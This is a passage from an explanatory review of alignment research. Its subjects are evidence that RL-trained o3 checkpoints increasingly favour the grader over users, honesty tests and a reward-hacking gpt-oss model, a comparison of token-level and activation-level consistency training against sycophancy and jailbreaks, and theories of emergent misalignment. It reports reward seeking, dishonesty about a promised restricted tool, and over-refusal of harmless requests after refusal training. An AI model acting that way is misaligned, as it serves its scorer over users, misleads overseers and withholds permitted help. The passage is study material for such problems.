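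They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader that scores the model's work rewards a certain coding style, and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Any fondness for the style that both copies share cancels out. A model that follows its users instead has a negative gap.

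Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. This comparison is a useful control because, if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, their behaviour should have become more sensitive to those authorities too.

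The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or task completion affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's.

The researchers checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, the grader gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the ordinary model. They also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which authority each one favoured.

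This result is good evidence that rewarding outputs can change what a model's choices depend on. But it comes from one training run, and the researchers measured behaviour, not hidden states, so they don't show how the model represents its grader. The result also matters for refusals, because if the poison-gas model refuses because it expects a grader to reward refusing, it might help a user once it has evidence that nobody is grading.

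### Training on words or on hidden states

A developer who wants to change the computation could include the hidden states directly in the loss. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this with ordinary training on text. The researchers wanted a model to respond to $x'$, a prompt with a misleading addition, as it would to the plain prompt $x$. The addition might be a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses.

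Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on tokens. The original model, with weights $\theta_0$, answers the plain prompt, and training makes that answer $y$ more likely after the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead moves the hidden states for the altered prompt towards the original model's hidden states for the plain prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathrm{mean}_{t,\ell}\, \big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

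The mean covers every layer $\ell$ and the tokens $t$ that both versions share at the end of the prompt. ACT doesn't train on any response.

One experiment suggested that ACT would work well. When the researchers copied the plain prompt's hidden states into a small Gemma model's run on the altered prompt, at every layer, the model resisted the user's wrong opinion 86% of the time instead of 49%. The table shows the results of training larger models, separately for wrong opinions and jailbreaks. The harmless requests in the table are ones that look harmful.

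| Model and test | Before | ACT (hidden states) | BCT (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, resists wrong opinions | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, jailbreaks that succeed | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers harmless requests | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists wrong opinions | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
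| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers harmless requests | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

The two methods worked about equally well against wrong opinions. Against jailbreaks, training on tokens worked far better but made the models refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or much more effective, and report that they were wrong.

The methods also changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the hidden states that ACT tries to bring together, and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. So a model can learn to answer as if the misleading text weren't there without processing the prompt as if it weren't there. If the researchers measured distance from the original model's hidden states, as ACT's loss does, part of the increase may be general drift.

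This comparison does not show that hidden states are a poor target in general. ACT trained hidden states only at the end of each prompt, because training on the whole prompt made the models unstable, and it gave its loss a very small weight. Both methods assume that the model responds well to the plain prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

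### Why some training spreads

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some training on outputs has wide effects. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation of emergent misalignment is based on its own mix of models and datasets, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another. Researchers have tested some of them individually.

Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, and found that variety was a major reason why models applied an implanted fact to new tasks. How widely misalignment spreads seems to depend on whether any examples show the model behaving differently. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, harmless chats left the bad behaviour in place but restricted it to prompts that looked like code. The counting network also fits this pattern, since no training example contradicted its shortcut of adding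 one to its old answer.

A second idea is that a general trait may fit the data more easily than a narrow rule. "Give bad answers" is simpler than "give bad answers about cars and good ones about everything else", and training on car advice alone never penalises the simpler version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a direct test by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule for one model and one dataset. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data as well and was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. This is weak evidence for the idea, because they changed only the schedule and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

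Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to fit into this account. By the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable, their models had learned, on average, 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. If the general trait were the easiest way to fit the data, we would expect it to appear along with the skill. The trait may have been growing before it could be detected, as the toxic persona feature did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has reported tracking that feature through these runs.

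The third idea is that the effects of training spread when it draws on something the model already has. The steering experiments support this, as does the finding that implanted facts took hold most firmly when they were plausible. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's hidden states for the questions alone to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless a fine-tuned model's answers were. The rest presumably depends partly on the training data, since different datasets misalign the same model in different ways.

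The role of earlier safety training is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training about equally misaligned, and that under RL, the version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it. The effect of model size is just as uncertain. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

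The harmless examples are therefore important for the poison-gas model. If its developer trains it only on refusals of dangerous requests, refusing everything fits the data as well as recognising danger does. The models that In and colleagues trained this way refused most harmless requests that looked harmful. But contrasting examples can teach the wrong condition, as the fish recipes show. If all the dangerous requests in the training data are in English and mention poison, the model may learn to refuse only when both are true.
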